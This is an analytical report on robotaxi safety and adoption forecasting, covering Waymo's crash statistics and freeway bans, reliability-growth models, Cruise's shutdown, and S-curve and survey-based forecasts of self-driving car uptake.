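Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million in *Driving to Safety*. When it published an update on its first 170 million miles, it was driving more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). At that pace, it would take about 16 months to drive 275 million miles.

The next table compares Waymo's crashes with the number the company estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts come from Waymo's published rates and differences.

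| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Waymo's true rate is uncertain because it had only three serious crashes, but even the 95 percent upper bound is about a seventh of the human rate.

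The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the human crash rates. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo's cars have 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles, mostly because the estimated human rate is much higher in San Francisco.

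The average driver is also a fairly low standard. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol played a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes, so a car that matched the average driver would be worse than a sober one. Waymo's margin over the average driver is probably large enough that its cars are also safer than sober drivers, at least on serious crashes.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, traffic would have killed about three people over 271 million miles. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. Other drivers caused crashes like this, but the human rate also includes people who were hit through no fault of their own. If fatal crashes count regardless of fault, Waymo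 hasn't yet driven far enough to pass the RAND test.

The harder objection is that different versions of Waymo's system drove the 271 million miles. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated driving at MIT's AgeLab, points out that the company keeps changing its software and vehicles. Miles driven by the 2023 software may be weak evidence about the version on the road today.

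Whether a company can test a software version on the road before replacing it depends on the kind of crash. If one version drove 4 million miles a week without a serious-injury crash, it would take less than four weeks to show that its rate was below the human one. For deaths it would take 16 months, and Waymo will probably change the software long before then. So a company can check each version for serious injuries, but for deaths it has to rely on data from older versions, simulation and engineering arguments.

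Waymo's safety record averages over successive versions of its software. If each version is better than the last, the record understates how safe the current one is. However, an update can introduce a new fault that miles driven before the update would not reveal. Waymo (2026) says its software goes through a formal safety review, with published acceptance criteria, before deployment.

### The march of nines

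Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 99 percent of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.9 percent has three. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, and the slow progress from one nine to the next is called the "march of nines."

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI team until 2022, made the phrase widely known in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

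Musk used the same phrase on Tesla's July 2026 earnings call, calling the march of nines the only thing really constraining the growth of Tesla's robotaxi service and giving 99.999999 percent as the ideal, according to StatementDog's transcript, *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). But he didn't say what should succeed that often. The target is one failure in 100 million miles if he meant each mile, or one in 800 million miles if he meant each ride and a ride takes eight miles of driving.

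Nor does a count of nines mean much until someone says what a failure is. This table uses a mile as the unit throughout.

| Event | Average miles between events | Reliability per mile |
|---|---|---|
| A Waymo stops for remote help in California | 200 | 99.5% |
| A human driver is in an injury crash | 265,000 | 99.9996% |
| A Waymo is in an injury crash | 1.5 million | 99.99993% |
| A human driver is in a serious-injury crash | 4.7 million | 99.99998% |
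| A Waymo is in a serious-injury crash | 90 million | 99.999999% |
| Someone dies in American traffic (2013) | 92 million | 99.999999% |

The same Waymo fleet therefore has two nines of reliability or eight, depending on which event counts as a failure. A company's claim to have added another nine means very little unless it defines the failure.

Tesla is much earlier in this process. Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president of AI software, said on the same call that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents". The 3/n rule implies only that the incident rate is below about 8 per million miles. That limit is twice the human rate for injury crashes in Waymo's cities, where human drivers would have had only one or two such crashes over the same distance. Tesla's cars could therefore be anywhere from very safe to somewhat worse than a human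 driver. Elluswamy's count also leaves out reports of other road users hitting stationary Teslas, while Waymo's includes crashes regardless of fault.

### How fast does reliability grow?

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers test it and fix its faults. James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, described the most widely used rule for it in the early 1960s. He plotted the failures of several machines, including jet engines and aircraft generators, against their hours of operation. The points fell close to straight lines on logarithmic scales.

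For a car, the rule is that the number of failures over m miles of driving is

failures = c × m^(1 − a)

where c is a constant and a is between 0 and 1. Dividing m by the number of failures gives the average distance between them, which grows as m^a. The current distance between failures is longer than this lifetime average, by a factor of 1 / (1 − a), because the average includes the bad early miles. If a is 0.4, the current car is 1.67 times as good as its lifetime record.

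To add a nine of reliability, making failures ten times as rare, a fleet has to multiply its cumulative miles by 10^(1/a). If the miles grow exponentially, each nine takes the same amount of time. This fits Karpathy's observation that every nine takes about the same work.

How many years this takes depends on how fast the fleet adds miles. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports that Waymo had driven 127 million miles by September 2025. Nine months later the total was 271.3 million, so it had doubled in about eight months. The table shows the time for a tenfold gain at that pace and at a faster one. The exponents are illustrative, since nobody has established the right value for driverless cars.

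| Exponent a | Increase in cumulative miles | Years if miles double every 6 months | Years if miles double every 8.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,154 times | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.4 | 316 times | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 3.3 | 4.6 |

A fleet that stops growing would take far longer. If Waymo kept driving 4 million miles a week and a were 0.4, it would need about 400 years to multiply its cumulative miles by 316. A small fleet can double its miles much faster at first. Musk said in July that Tesla's robotaxi miles were growing by more than 10 percent a week. At exactly 10 percent, cumulative miles would double about every seven weeks, and the 316-fold increase would take about 14 months if Tesla could sustain that growth.

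The rule describes programs in which engineers study each failure and correct its cause. Driving more miles doesn't fix faults by itself. Simulation can help engineers find faults without driving, and a redesign can suddenly make the car much better or worse.

Researchers have tested models of this kind on disengagements, the occasions when a person takes over from a test car's automated driving system. California required companies to report these every year. In *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events* (2018), Robert Merkel fitted two standard software engineering models to data on two companies' cars. One, the Musa-Okumoto model, estimated current reliability well and was a reasonable predictor of later disengagements.

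That result matters because the Musa-Okumoto model predicts much faster improvement than Duane's rule with an exponent of 0.4. Under Musa-Okumoto, the distance between failures grows linearly with cumulative miles, so a tenfold gain takes at most ten times the miles. At Waymo's recent pace, that would take about 2.25 years, compared with 5.7 under Duane's rule.

Jie Min, Yili Hong and colleagues studied four companies' disengagements in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They compared standard software-reliability models with a flexible curve that assumes no particular law of improvement.

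Waymo's filings show how much an estimate of reliability growth can depend on the years compared. Google's cars disengaged about once every 1,240 miles in the first report, which covered the period to November 2015. Waymo reported one disengagement every 30,000 miles in 2020 but one every 8,000 in 2021, probably because it was testing newer cars on San Francisco's busier streets. Reliability grew with an exponent of about 1.3 if we compare the first report with 2020, but about 0.7 if we compare it with 2021. Disengagements also depend on how cautious the test drivers are, so they are a poor substitute for crash data.

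Between Waymo's updates at 170 million and 271 million miles, its reduction in serious-injury crashes rose from 92 to 95 percent, but its reduction in all injury crashes stayed at 82 percent. An exponent of 0.4 would have raised the second figure to about 85 percent.

One likely reason is that Waymo doesn't control other drivers. Almost half of its remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. It has cut these by 48 percent, compared with 96 percent for crashes at intersections. In many of these front-to-rear collisions, another driver probably ran into the back of a Waymo. Better software can prevent only some of those crashes, so the overall crash rate may level off even while the software improves.

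### Why the bar rises with scale

At a constant failure rate, a fleet that drives ten times as far has ten times as many failures. If Waymo drove 4 million miles a week and kept its crash rate through June, it would be in a serious-injury crash about every five months. With ten times the miles, it would be in one every 16 days, so its crashes would be in the news more often even though passengers would be just as safe.

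Improving reliability offsets only part of the rise in failures as a fleet grows. If the distance between failures grows as cumulative miles to the power a, and weekly miles grow in proportion to cumulative miles, then failures per week grow as cumulative miles to the power 1 − a. With a = 0.4, a fleet ten times larger has about four times as many failures per week. The exponent a would have to be at least 1 to keep failures per week from rising.

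A growing fleet of driverless cars can have more incidents even as it makes roads safer, because each mile in a safer car replaces a mile driven by a person. If the public and regulators react to the number of incidents rather than the rate, a company has to keep lowering its rate as its fleet grows to stop the number from rising. Musk complained on the July call that American roads kill 30,000 to 40,000 people a year with little press attention, while a single injury caused by a Tesla robotaxi would make headlines worldwide. He also expected regulators to "immediately clamp down".

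Expansion can also raise the failure rate itself, since a new city has roads and customs that the software hasn't encountered. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes Waymo's cars facing unexpected situations as the company spread to 15 cities. Adding a new kind of road can have the same effect. Freeways have faster traffic, fewer places to stop and construction crews who may close a lane overnight.

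### How Waymo lost the freeways twice

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing there. In Phoenix, one of its cars on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19 drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

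Then, on May 18, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said in its filing that the software may have failed to recognize the construction zone, or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A safety committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

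Waymo paused freeway service in all its markets, saying it was working to "integrate recent technical learnings into our software", SFist (2026) reported. In June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The software update was meant to help cars recognize and prioritize construction zones, and slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered one. All the driverless cars had the new software by June 29.

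Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on June 25, but Sataua and Hubbard both say freeway rides gradually returned in late July. The June date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

The fix lasted a little over three months. On November 5, three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers weave across the lanes to slow everyone down. An officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

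On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The agency called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into zones where workers and equipment were present, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The DMV said these incursions happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18.

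The order became public on November 17. By then Waymo had stopped freeway rides elsewhere too, to "evaluate our performance", as it told Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the pause affected five of the company's 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo kept carrying passengers on surface streets and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

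In its defense, Waymo said the November incidents were largely isolated and involved no injuries or crashes. It also cited its reductions of 82 percent in injury crashes and 95 percent in serious ones.

Those figures don't resolve the DMV's complaint, though. The human crash rates Waymo uses for comparison exclude freeways, so the 95 percent figure doesn't show how its cars compare with human drivers there. A crash rate also doesn't count the times a car drives among road workers without hitting anyone. If that happens often enough, someone will probably get hurt, but the danger won't appear in the crash statistics until then.

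Reimer didn't dispute that Waymo's numbers might hold up. He argued that matching human drivers is a reasonable start, but that people expect robots to do better. "If you're going to expand, it's gotta be magnitudes safer," he told Sataua. He also thought companies would earn more trust if they were open about their cars' limits and the people who help the cars remotely.

If one order of magnitude is enough, Waymo already meets Reimer's standard for serious-injury crashes, which are about 19 times rarer than with human drivers. Injury crashes of all kinds are only 5.6 times rarer. With a = 0.4 and miles doubling every eight months, they would become ten times rarer in about a year and a half, unless other drivers' mistakes limit the improvement.

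The freeway events also show a weakness in the mileage statistics. The 3/n rule holds only if failures are independent, but Waymo's cars run the same software and tend to make the same mistake in the same place. The 16 cars that entered construction zones did so on only four separate days. A thousand Waymos passing the same cones might fail together, which would be unlikely with a thousand human drivers. Sharing software also means that one correction can improve every car at once.

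The June fix may well have helped. Cars entered construction zones on three days in under six weeks that spring, and the DMV named only one such day after the rides returned. Waymo hasn't published its freeway mileage, so nobody outside the company can calculate how the rate per mile changed. The DMV was not satisfied with a lower rate while workers were still finding robotaxis in their closures.

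One bad incident has ended a robotaxi business before. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) uses the case of Cruise to show how quickly this can happen. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck. Waymo is in a much stronger position because it lost the use of one type of road but kept the rest of its service.

To resume driving on freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports that the DMV gave no timeline. The DMV hasn't announced a target failure rate either.

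Suppose Waymo had to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its cars wrongly enter a construction zone less than once per 10,000 approaches. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 30,000 approaches with no mistakes, which would take 100 days at 300 approaches a day. A single mistake would extend the test to about 158 days, and if Waymo changed the software to correct it, the DMV could reasonably ask the company to start again.

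## What does a reliability threshold do to an S-curve forecast?

A reliability threshold delays the start of an S-curve by an unknown amount of time. It also makes the curve's ceiling depend on where the cars are allowed to drive, and it can make a fleet shrink, which a logistic curve can't show. For forecasts a few years ahead, the length of the delay usually matters most.

### An unknown start date

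Suppose a company has 1,000 robotaxis and can't add more until they are reliable enough, which happens in year T. From then on, the fleet follows a logistic curve:

N(t) = 1,000 before T

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/1,000 − 1) × exp(−r(t − T))) from T onward

The fleet doubles every six months at first, so r is about 1.39 a year. All these inputs are invented. The table shows the fleet's size at year 5.

| Growth starts in year | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 10 million |
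|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204,000 | 250,000 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 64,000 |
| 3 | 15,800 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Raising the ceiling tenfold adds 22 percent to the fleet if growth starts in year 1, and almost nothing if it starts in year 4. Delaying the start from year 1 to year 2 cuts the fleet by 70 to 75 percent.

While a fleet is far below its ceiling, a one-year delay divides its size at any later date by exp(r), which is 4 here. If the fleet doubled each year, the same delay would divide its size by 2. So the faster the growth a forecaster expects, the more the forecast depends on the start date.

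Over longer periods, the ceiling matters more than the start date. If growth starts in year 1, the fleet at year 10 is 996,000 cars with the lower ceiling and 9.6 million with the higher one. With the lower ceiling, delaying the start to year 4 reduces the year-10 fleet to 804,000.

An ordinary logistic curve can describe any of these fleets once growth begins, because a later start only delays the midpoint by the same amount. But before growth begins, we can't estimate T, r or K from the data. If we put three equal fleet counts into the three-point formula used earlier for Waymo's rides, we get zero divided by zero.

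A forecaster can still assign probabilities to the start date. Suppose growth is equally likely to start in any of years 1 to 5, and the fleet's ceiling is a million. The average fleet at year 5 is then 57,000, but the median is only about 16,000, because most of the average comes from the case in which growth starts in year 1.

One way to estimate T is to extrapolate reliability growth, but small mistakes about the threshold have large effects. If the distance between failures grows as cumulative miles to the power 0.4, and those miles double every eight months, it takes 20 months to halve the failure rate. So if a regulator requires half the failure rate the forecaster assumed, growth starts 20 months late. While the fleet is still far below its ceiling, it is then about a tenth of the forecast size. The delay could well be longer, because a company that can't add cars will struggle to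 keep doubling its miles.

### How long earlier products waited

Another way to estimate T is to look at how long earlier products took to catch on. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis (1997) studied US household durables. They dated each product's takeoff to the first year its sales growth crossed a threshold, which they set higher for products with small sales.

The 16 products launched after the Second World War took six years on average to take off, compared with 18 years for products launched before it. By takeoff, the price of the postwar products had fallen to 63 percent of the launch price, and they had reached only 1.7 percent of their market. At takeoff, sales rose abruptly, by more than 400 percent on average.

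Golder and Tellis also built a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a product will take off in a given year if it hasn't already. Price and market penetration were strongly associated with takeoff. The model's expected error was 1.9 years for forecasts made at launch and 1.2 years for forecasts made one year ahead, which they considered a tremendous improvement on assuming that takeoff takes six years. But for the invented fleet, an error of 1.9 years would change the forecast by a factor of about 14, and an error of 1.2 years by a factor of about 5.

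*The International Takeoff of New Products* (Tellis, Stremersch and Yin, 2003) applied a similar method to 137 product launches across 16 European countries. Takeoff again took six years on average, but kitchen and laundry appliances took about four times as long as entertainment products, and Mediterranean countries took about twice as long as Scandinavian ones.

Most of these products worked acceptably from the start, so their waits may be a poor guide to the wait for a machine that isn't yet reliable enough to use. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) is more relevant because it argues that sales start low when the first versions of a product are primitive, and take off as new firms enter and quality improves. In its sample of 30 American innovations, sales took off an average of 14 years after commercialization.

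*Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) covers larger machines. Bento and Wilson define the formative phase as the period in which a technology, its makers and the rules around it develop enough for large-scale growth. In their main estimate, the phase starts with the first commercial product that led to a continuing series and ends when 2.5 percent of potential adopters have adopted the technology.

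Across 16 technologies, the formative phase lasted 22 years on average, with a median of 20. Fluid catalytic cracking, an oil-refining process, took 4 years, and stationary steam engines took 85. Jet aircraft took 7, mobile phones 14 and cars 23. Eleven of the 16 took between 13 and 25 years. Measuring from the earliest plausible start to the latest plausible end raises the average to 75 years.

Technologies that could readily replace an existing one tended to have shorter formative phases. Wind turbines, for example, could feed power into existing grids. Robotaxis use existing roads and do the work of existing taxis, which suggests a short formative phase, but their need for new rules and permits suggests a longer one. Bento and Wilson grouped the technologies this way by their own judgment, and it isn't obvious where they would have put robotaxis.

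Golder and Tellis found much shorter waits after World War II, but Bento and Wilson found no clear trend over time.

For robotaxis, these averages give dates that span 16 years. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and adding 6, 14 or 22 years gives 2026, 2034 or 2042.

When the formative phase ends also depends on how we define the market. Waymo's California rides reached 2.5 percent of the state's ride-hailing trips by March 2025, so by that measure the formative phase there is already over. If the potential market is every car trip in California, Waymo's share is still far below 2.5 percent.

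Bento and Wilson warn that their method can't be used to forecast new technologies, partly because some of their measures require a completed curve. Their sample also has survivorship bias, since it includes only technologies that reached a mass market.

### A ceiling that depends on where the cars may drive

The operating domain is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which a driverless system may run. Each part of it can have its own reliability threshold, so the ceiling at time t is a sum:

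K(t) = sum of Kᵢ over the parts of the domain open at time t

Here Kᵢ is the number of extra cars that part i can support.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that city streets can support 20,000 cars. Freeways open at the end of year 5 and add room for 80,000 more. Snowy cities open at the end of year 8 and add room for another 50,000. The fleet starts at 1,000 and has the same growth rate as before.

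| Year | Ceiling that year | Cars at end of year | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 3,478 | 3.48 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 9,143 | 2.63 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 15,422 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 18,618 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 19,636 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 49,427 | 2.52 |
| 7 | 100,000 | 79,631 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 93,989 | 1.18 |
| 9 | 150,000 | 130,550 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 150,000 | 144,614 | 1.11 |

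A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve at the end of year 4 would find a ceiling of exactly 20,000. The data have no noise and the equation is correct for those years, yet three years later the fleet is four times that ceiling. To do better, the forecaster would have needed to know that freeways were likely to open.

Forecasters can estimate the size of each part of the domain before any robotaxi drives there, using surveys of where and when people travel. But they can't simply add up the areas served, because a robotaxi can take a trip only if the whole route is inside its domain. If a service covers half the addresses in a city, and trips run between random addresses, it can serve only a quarter of them. Covering the other half then quadruples the number of possible trips. (Real trips are often short, so the share at the start would be higher than a quarter.)

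A service's operating hours matter too. Cruise's driverless service in central Austin initially ran from 10 p.m. to 5:30 a.m., Wednesday through Sunday, according to Transport Topics' *GM's Cruise Expands Robotaxi Service Despite Federal Safety Probe*. That is 37.5 hours, or 22 percent of the week.

Weather can affect either the ceiling or day-to-day service. If an operator avoids snowy cities, it loses every trip there. If it opens in those cities but stops during storms, it may need almost as many cars as it would without snow, but it will give fewer rides. BNN Bloomberg reported that in 2022 Cruise was looking at Sun Belt states such as Arizona, Texas and Florida, where the weather is easier for driverless cars and the rules are looser.

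When a regulator lowers the ceiling, as California did by barring Waymo from its freeways, a forecaster can lower K, the ceiling in the logistic equation, by hand. But the equation gives no way to predict when a regulator will do this.

### How Cruise went from rapid growth to nothing

On a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling, a fleet below the ceiling always grows. The curve therefore leaves out declines like the one at Cruise, which General Motors (GM) bought in 2016.

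GM held an investor event in October 2021 to explain how it would double its revenue by 2030, according to GM's *General Motors to Outline Plans for Decade of Growth* (2021). Dan Ammann, then Cruise's chief executive, showed a chart titled "exponential Cruise fleet ramp" that reached a million or more vehicles by the end of the decade, NBC Washington reported. Cruise aimed for revenue of $1 billion in 2025 and $50 billion by the end of the decade.

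In 2022 Cruise had about 100 cars. That December its chief operating officer said it would enter many new markets and reach "thousands of vehicles" in 2023 (White, 2022, *GM's Cruise plans to enter 'a large number of markets' in 2023*).

On GM's earnings call in July 2023, Kyle Vogt, who had replaced Ammann, said Cruise had recently run 390 driverless cars at once and was giving more than 10,000 rides a week. Rides had grown by an average of 49 percent a month for six months, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *General Motors Q2 2023 Earnings Results & Report* (2023). Vogt called this "exponential growth" and promised to reach several times that scale within another six months.

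If Cruise's rides had kept growing 49 percent a month, doubling about every 53 days, it would have been giving about 109,000 rides a week by January 2024 and 1.2 million by July 2024. It was giving no driverless rides on either date.

Cruise first cut its fleet in August 2023, when it agreed to halve the number of cars in San Francisco while the state investigated a crash, Fortune (2023) reported. On October 2, another vehicle hit a pedestrian there and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and traveled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

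According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), Cruise met officials the next day and showed them a video that ended at the first stop. The DMV learned about the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage on October 13.

On October 24 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. It cited both the cars' performance and misrepresentation of safety information, and said there was "no set time for a suspension" (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet, including the cars outside California.

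Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) traced the car's behavior to its collision-detection software, which had mistaken the impact for a side collision. All 950 units of the driverless system had the same fault. Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

In mid-2023 Cruise drove a million miles in 49 days. At that pace, the fault would have led to such a collision once every 1.3 to 13 years. A fault that rare would have been almost impossible to find by counting failures in the company's past mileage. The DMV also objected to what Cruise had failed to tell it, a reason for the suspension that no reliability model covers.

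Claims Journal (2023) reported that GM said in November it would pause production of the Origin, Cruise's purpose-built van, and that Vogt told staff GM had already made hundreds of them. Cruise corrected the software and later resumed testing with safety drivers, but it never returned to driverless passenger service.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxi business, Cruise, citing the time and money needed to scale up and an increasingly competitive market. It expected the restructuring to save more than $1 billion a year (GM 2024). Cruise had lost more than $10 billion from operations since 2016 and taken in less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*.

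A forecaster can allow for such reversals by estimating the yearly chance that an operator will stop. If that chance were 10 percent, to pick an illustrative figure, the operator would have a 41 percent chance of stopping within five years, however well its growth fit a curve until then. Too few robotaxi companies have operated at scale for anyone to estimate the true figure with much confidence.

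### Do many small thresholds average out?

The best defense of the plain logistic curve is that it was meant to describe a whole market, not one company in one city. A country has hundreds of cities, and several companies may compete in each. If cities open on different dates, and those dates form a bell curve, the number of open cities follows a cumulative bell curve, which looks much like a logistic. A closure in one city would barely change the national total.

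The Cruise case gives this argument some support. In July 2023 Cruise was giving more than 43,000 rides a month across all its cities, and Waymo gave 38,473 in California that September. Cruise's exit removed roughly half of that combined total. By March 2024, Waymo's California rides alone had made up the loss, so the gap is hard to see on a chart that runs to 2026.

The plain curve also has fewer numbers to estimate. A threshold model needs a start date and a size for each part of the domain, plus the chance of a reversal. The extra detail may not improve the forecasts, as with the complex telecommunications curves that Meade and Islam tested.

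But averaging works well only if the cities are fairly independent. Suppose there are 100 cities, and each has a 50 percent chance of being open by some date. If they are independent, the share open will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 50 percent. If the correlation between any two cities is 0.3, the typical deviation is 28 points, about the same as for three independent cities, and adding more cities would hardly reduce it.

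An operator's robotaxi services in different cities are unlikely to be independent of each other, because they all run much the same software. Cruise stopped service in every city after a crash in one, and Waymo paused freeway rides in other states after California acted. Waymo could replace Cruise's rides because it had its own software and permits.

Golder and Tellis's results also count against the defense. Their sales figures combined the decisions of many households, yet sales jumped sharply at takeoff. Averaging over many buyers doesn't smooth the curve if they are all waiting for the same improvement or price cut.

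Testing the defense would require monthly counts of cars in service for each operator in each city, the dates on which regulators granted or withdrew permission, and the dates on which operators added or dropped hours, roads and types of weather. The data should include cities where an operator tested but never opened, since leaving those out would make the waits look too short.

Researchers could then fit a logistic curve to the total up to some past date, fit a threshold model to the city data using only what people knew at the time, and compare how well each predicted the next two years. They could also measure how often services in different cities open or close at the same time. California's quarterly files are a start, but they cover only one state and have mostly described one company since Cruise left.

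If cities served by the same operator tend to stop together while rival operators keep going, the number of operators affects the width of a forecast's range more than the number of cities does. A forecast for 100 cities that all depend on one company's software should then have nearly as wide a range as a forecast for one city.

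## What was forecast for self-driving cars, and what happened?

Most forecasts for self-driving cars predicted dates that were too early, and most didn't use an S-curve. Instead, executives announced plans, analysts projected sales and consultants surveyed experts. A few researchers did use S-curves, to forecast how fast private buyers would adopt driverless cars once they went on sale. Those sales have barely begun, so the curves are still untested, but most of the launch dates they assumed were too early.

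The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) concludes that predictions of when self-driving cars would be deployed "have tended to be overly optimistic". Some forecasts were too pessimistic, though. Many observers wrote off robotaxis at the end of 2023, but Waymo's monthly rides in California grew 18-fold between March 2024 and September 2026.

Whether a forecast was right depends on what the forecaster meant by self-driving. On the industry's usual scale, a Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, drives itself only in certain places and conditions, while a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere in all normal conditions. According to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), robotaxis run commercially in more than 20 cities worldwide, but Level 5 cars are not currently in sight.

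### Models of private buyers

The purest S-curve forecast is in *Market Penetration Model for Autonomous Vehicles* by Lavasani, Jin and Du (2016). They used a generalized Bass model, in which conditions such as price can speed up or slow down adoption. Mishra, Talebian and Simpson (2017) point out in *Modeling Adoption of Technological Innovations and Infrastructure Impacts in a Smart City* that the forecast relied on data from hybrid cars, cell phones and the internet because nobody had bought a driverless car yet. Lavasani, Jin and Du assumed that the cars would go on sale in 2025 and that 75 percent of American households would eventually buy one, with the market saturating around 2060.

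No company sold the public a car in 2025 that could drive unsupervised. Tesla didn't open Cybercab orders until November 2026, so the launch was almost two years late at best, and there are no sales figures to compare with the curve.

A Bass model's forecast depends heavily on the launch date. With the coefficients from the first section's example (p = 0.001 and q = 0.41), self-driving cars launched in 2025 would reach 13 percent of their ceiling by 2035. A 2028 launch would bring them to only 4 percent by then, even if the model were right about everything else.

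For *Forecasting Americans’ Long-Term Adoption of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (2017), Bansal and Kockelman surveyed 2,167 Americans in June 2015 and simulated households' car purchases year by year, rather than assuming an S-curve. A household buying a new car chose full self-driving if it was willing to pay more than the price, which started at $40,000 in 2015 and fell by 5 or 10 percent a year. About 59 percent of respondents would pay nothing for full self-driving.

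In the four scenarios where willingness to pay didn't grow, 5.2 to 11.1 percent of private vehicles would be fully self-driving by 2025. Even the low figure would mean more than 10 million cars, but the actual number was essentially zero. The whole error comes from the launch date, because the model put a price on full self-driving from the start and let any simulated household willing to pay enough buy it years before anyone was selling it.

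The assumed price may also have been too high, an error in the opposite direction. Bansal and Kockelman assumed that adding self-driving to a car would cost $40,000, which would still be about $22,000 in 2027 after falling 5 percent a year. Tesla is asking $29,990 for an entire Cybercab. If owners can use the car without supervision, adoption after launch could be faster than in the model's slower scenarios.

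For 2045, the model's forecasts ranged from 24.8 to 87.2 percent of vehicles, depending on how fast prices fell and willingness to pay rose. Mishra and colleagues considered that range too broad to be conclusive. But the Eno Center for Transportation's *Preparing Our Towns & Cities for a Fleet of Self-Driving Vehicles* gives the result as 70 to 87 percent, which leaves out the scenarios with slower adoption.

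Mishra and Talebian used a survey of University of Memphis employees to build a model in which simulated people influence one another's decisions to buy self-driving cars. According to SSTI's *When will everyone have a Connected Autonomous Vehicle?* (2018), they questioned industry estimates of a nearly all-autonomous fleet by 2050 because people tend to put off adopting radical innovations. In the version they published in 2018, the fleet became nearly all autonomous by about 2050 only if prices fell by 15 or 20 percent a year. Their 2017 draft noted that manufacturers were promising some level of automation by 2020, but a model of how buyers influence each other can't test that promise.

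One later model avoids the problem by counting years from launch. *A General Framework to Forecast the Adoption of Novel Products* (2022), based on a survey of 1,495 Nashville residents, forecasts a market share of around 80 percent 31 years after launch, assuming an initial price of $60,000, a 5 percent price cut every year and 90 percent of buyers being satisfied. A late launch can't prove this forecast wrong, but a city planner would need a launch date from another source to apply it to a specific year, such as 2045.

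### A forecast that moved by a decade

Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute has been publishing and revising a forecast for self-driving cars since 2013. In *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions*, Litman (2026) says that new technologies generally follow an S-curve and uses earlier vehicle features to estimate how fast self-driving cars will spread. Automatic transmissions took about 50 years to reach 90 percent of new American vehicles. Air bags took 25 years to reach all of them, with the help of a federal mandate. Hybrids have been on sale since 1997 and have only about 4 percent of the market.

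Litman assumes that Level 5 cars will go on sale in the late 2020s, at a high price and with limited performance. His April 2026 edition gives these shares:

| Decade | New sales | Vehicles on the road | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030s | 2–5% | 1–2% | 1–4% |
| 2040s | 20–40% | 10–20% | 10–30% |
| 2050s | 40–60% | 20–40% | 30–50% |
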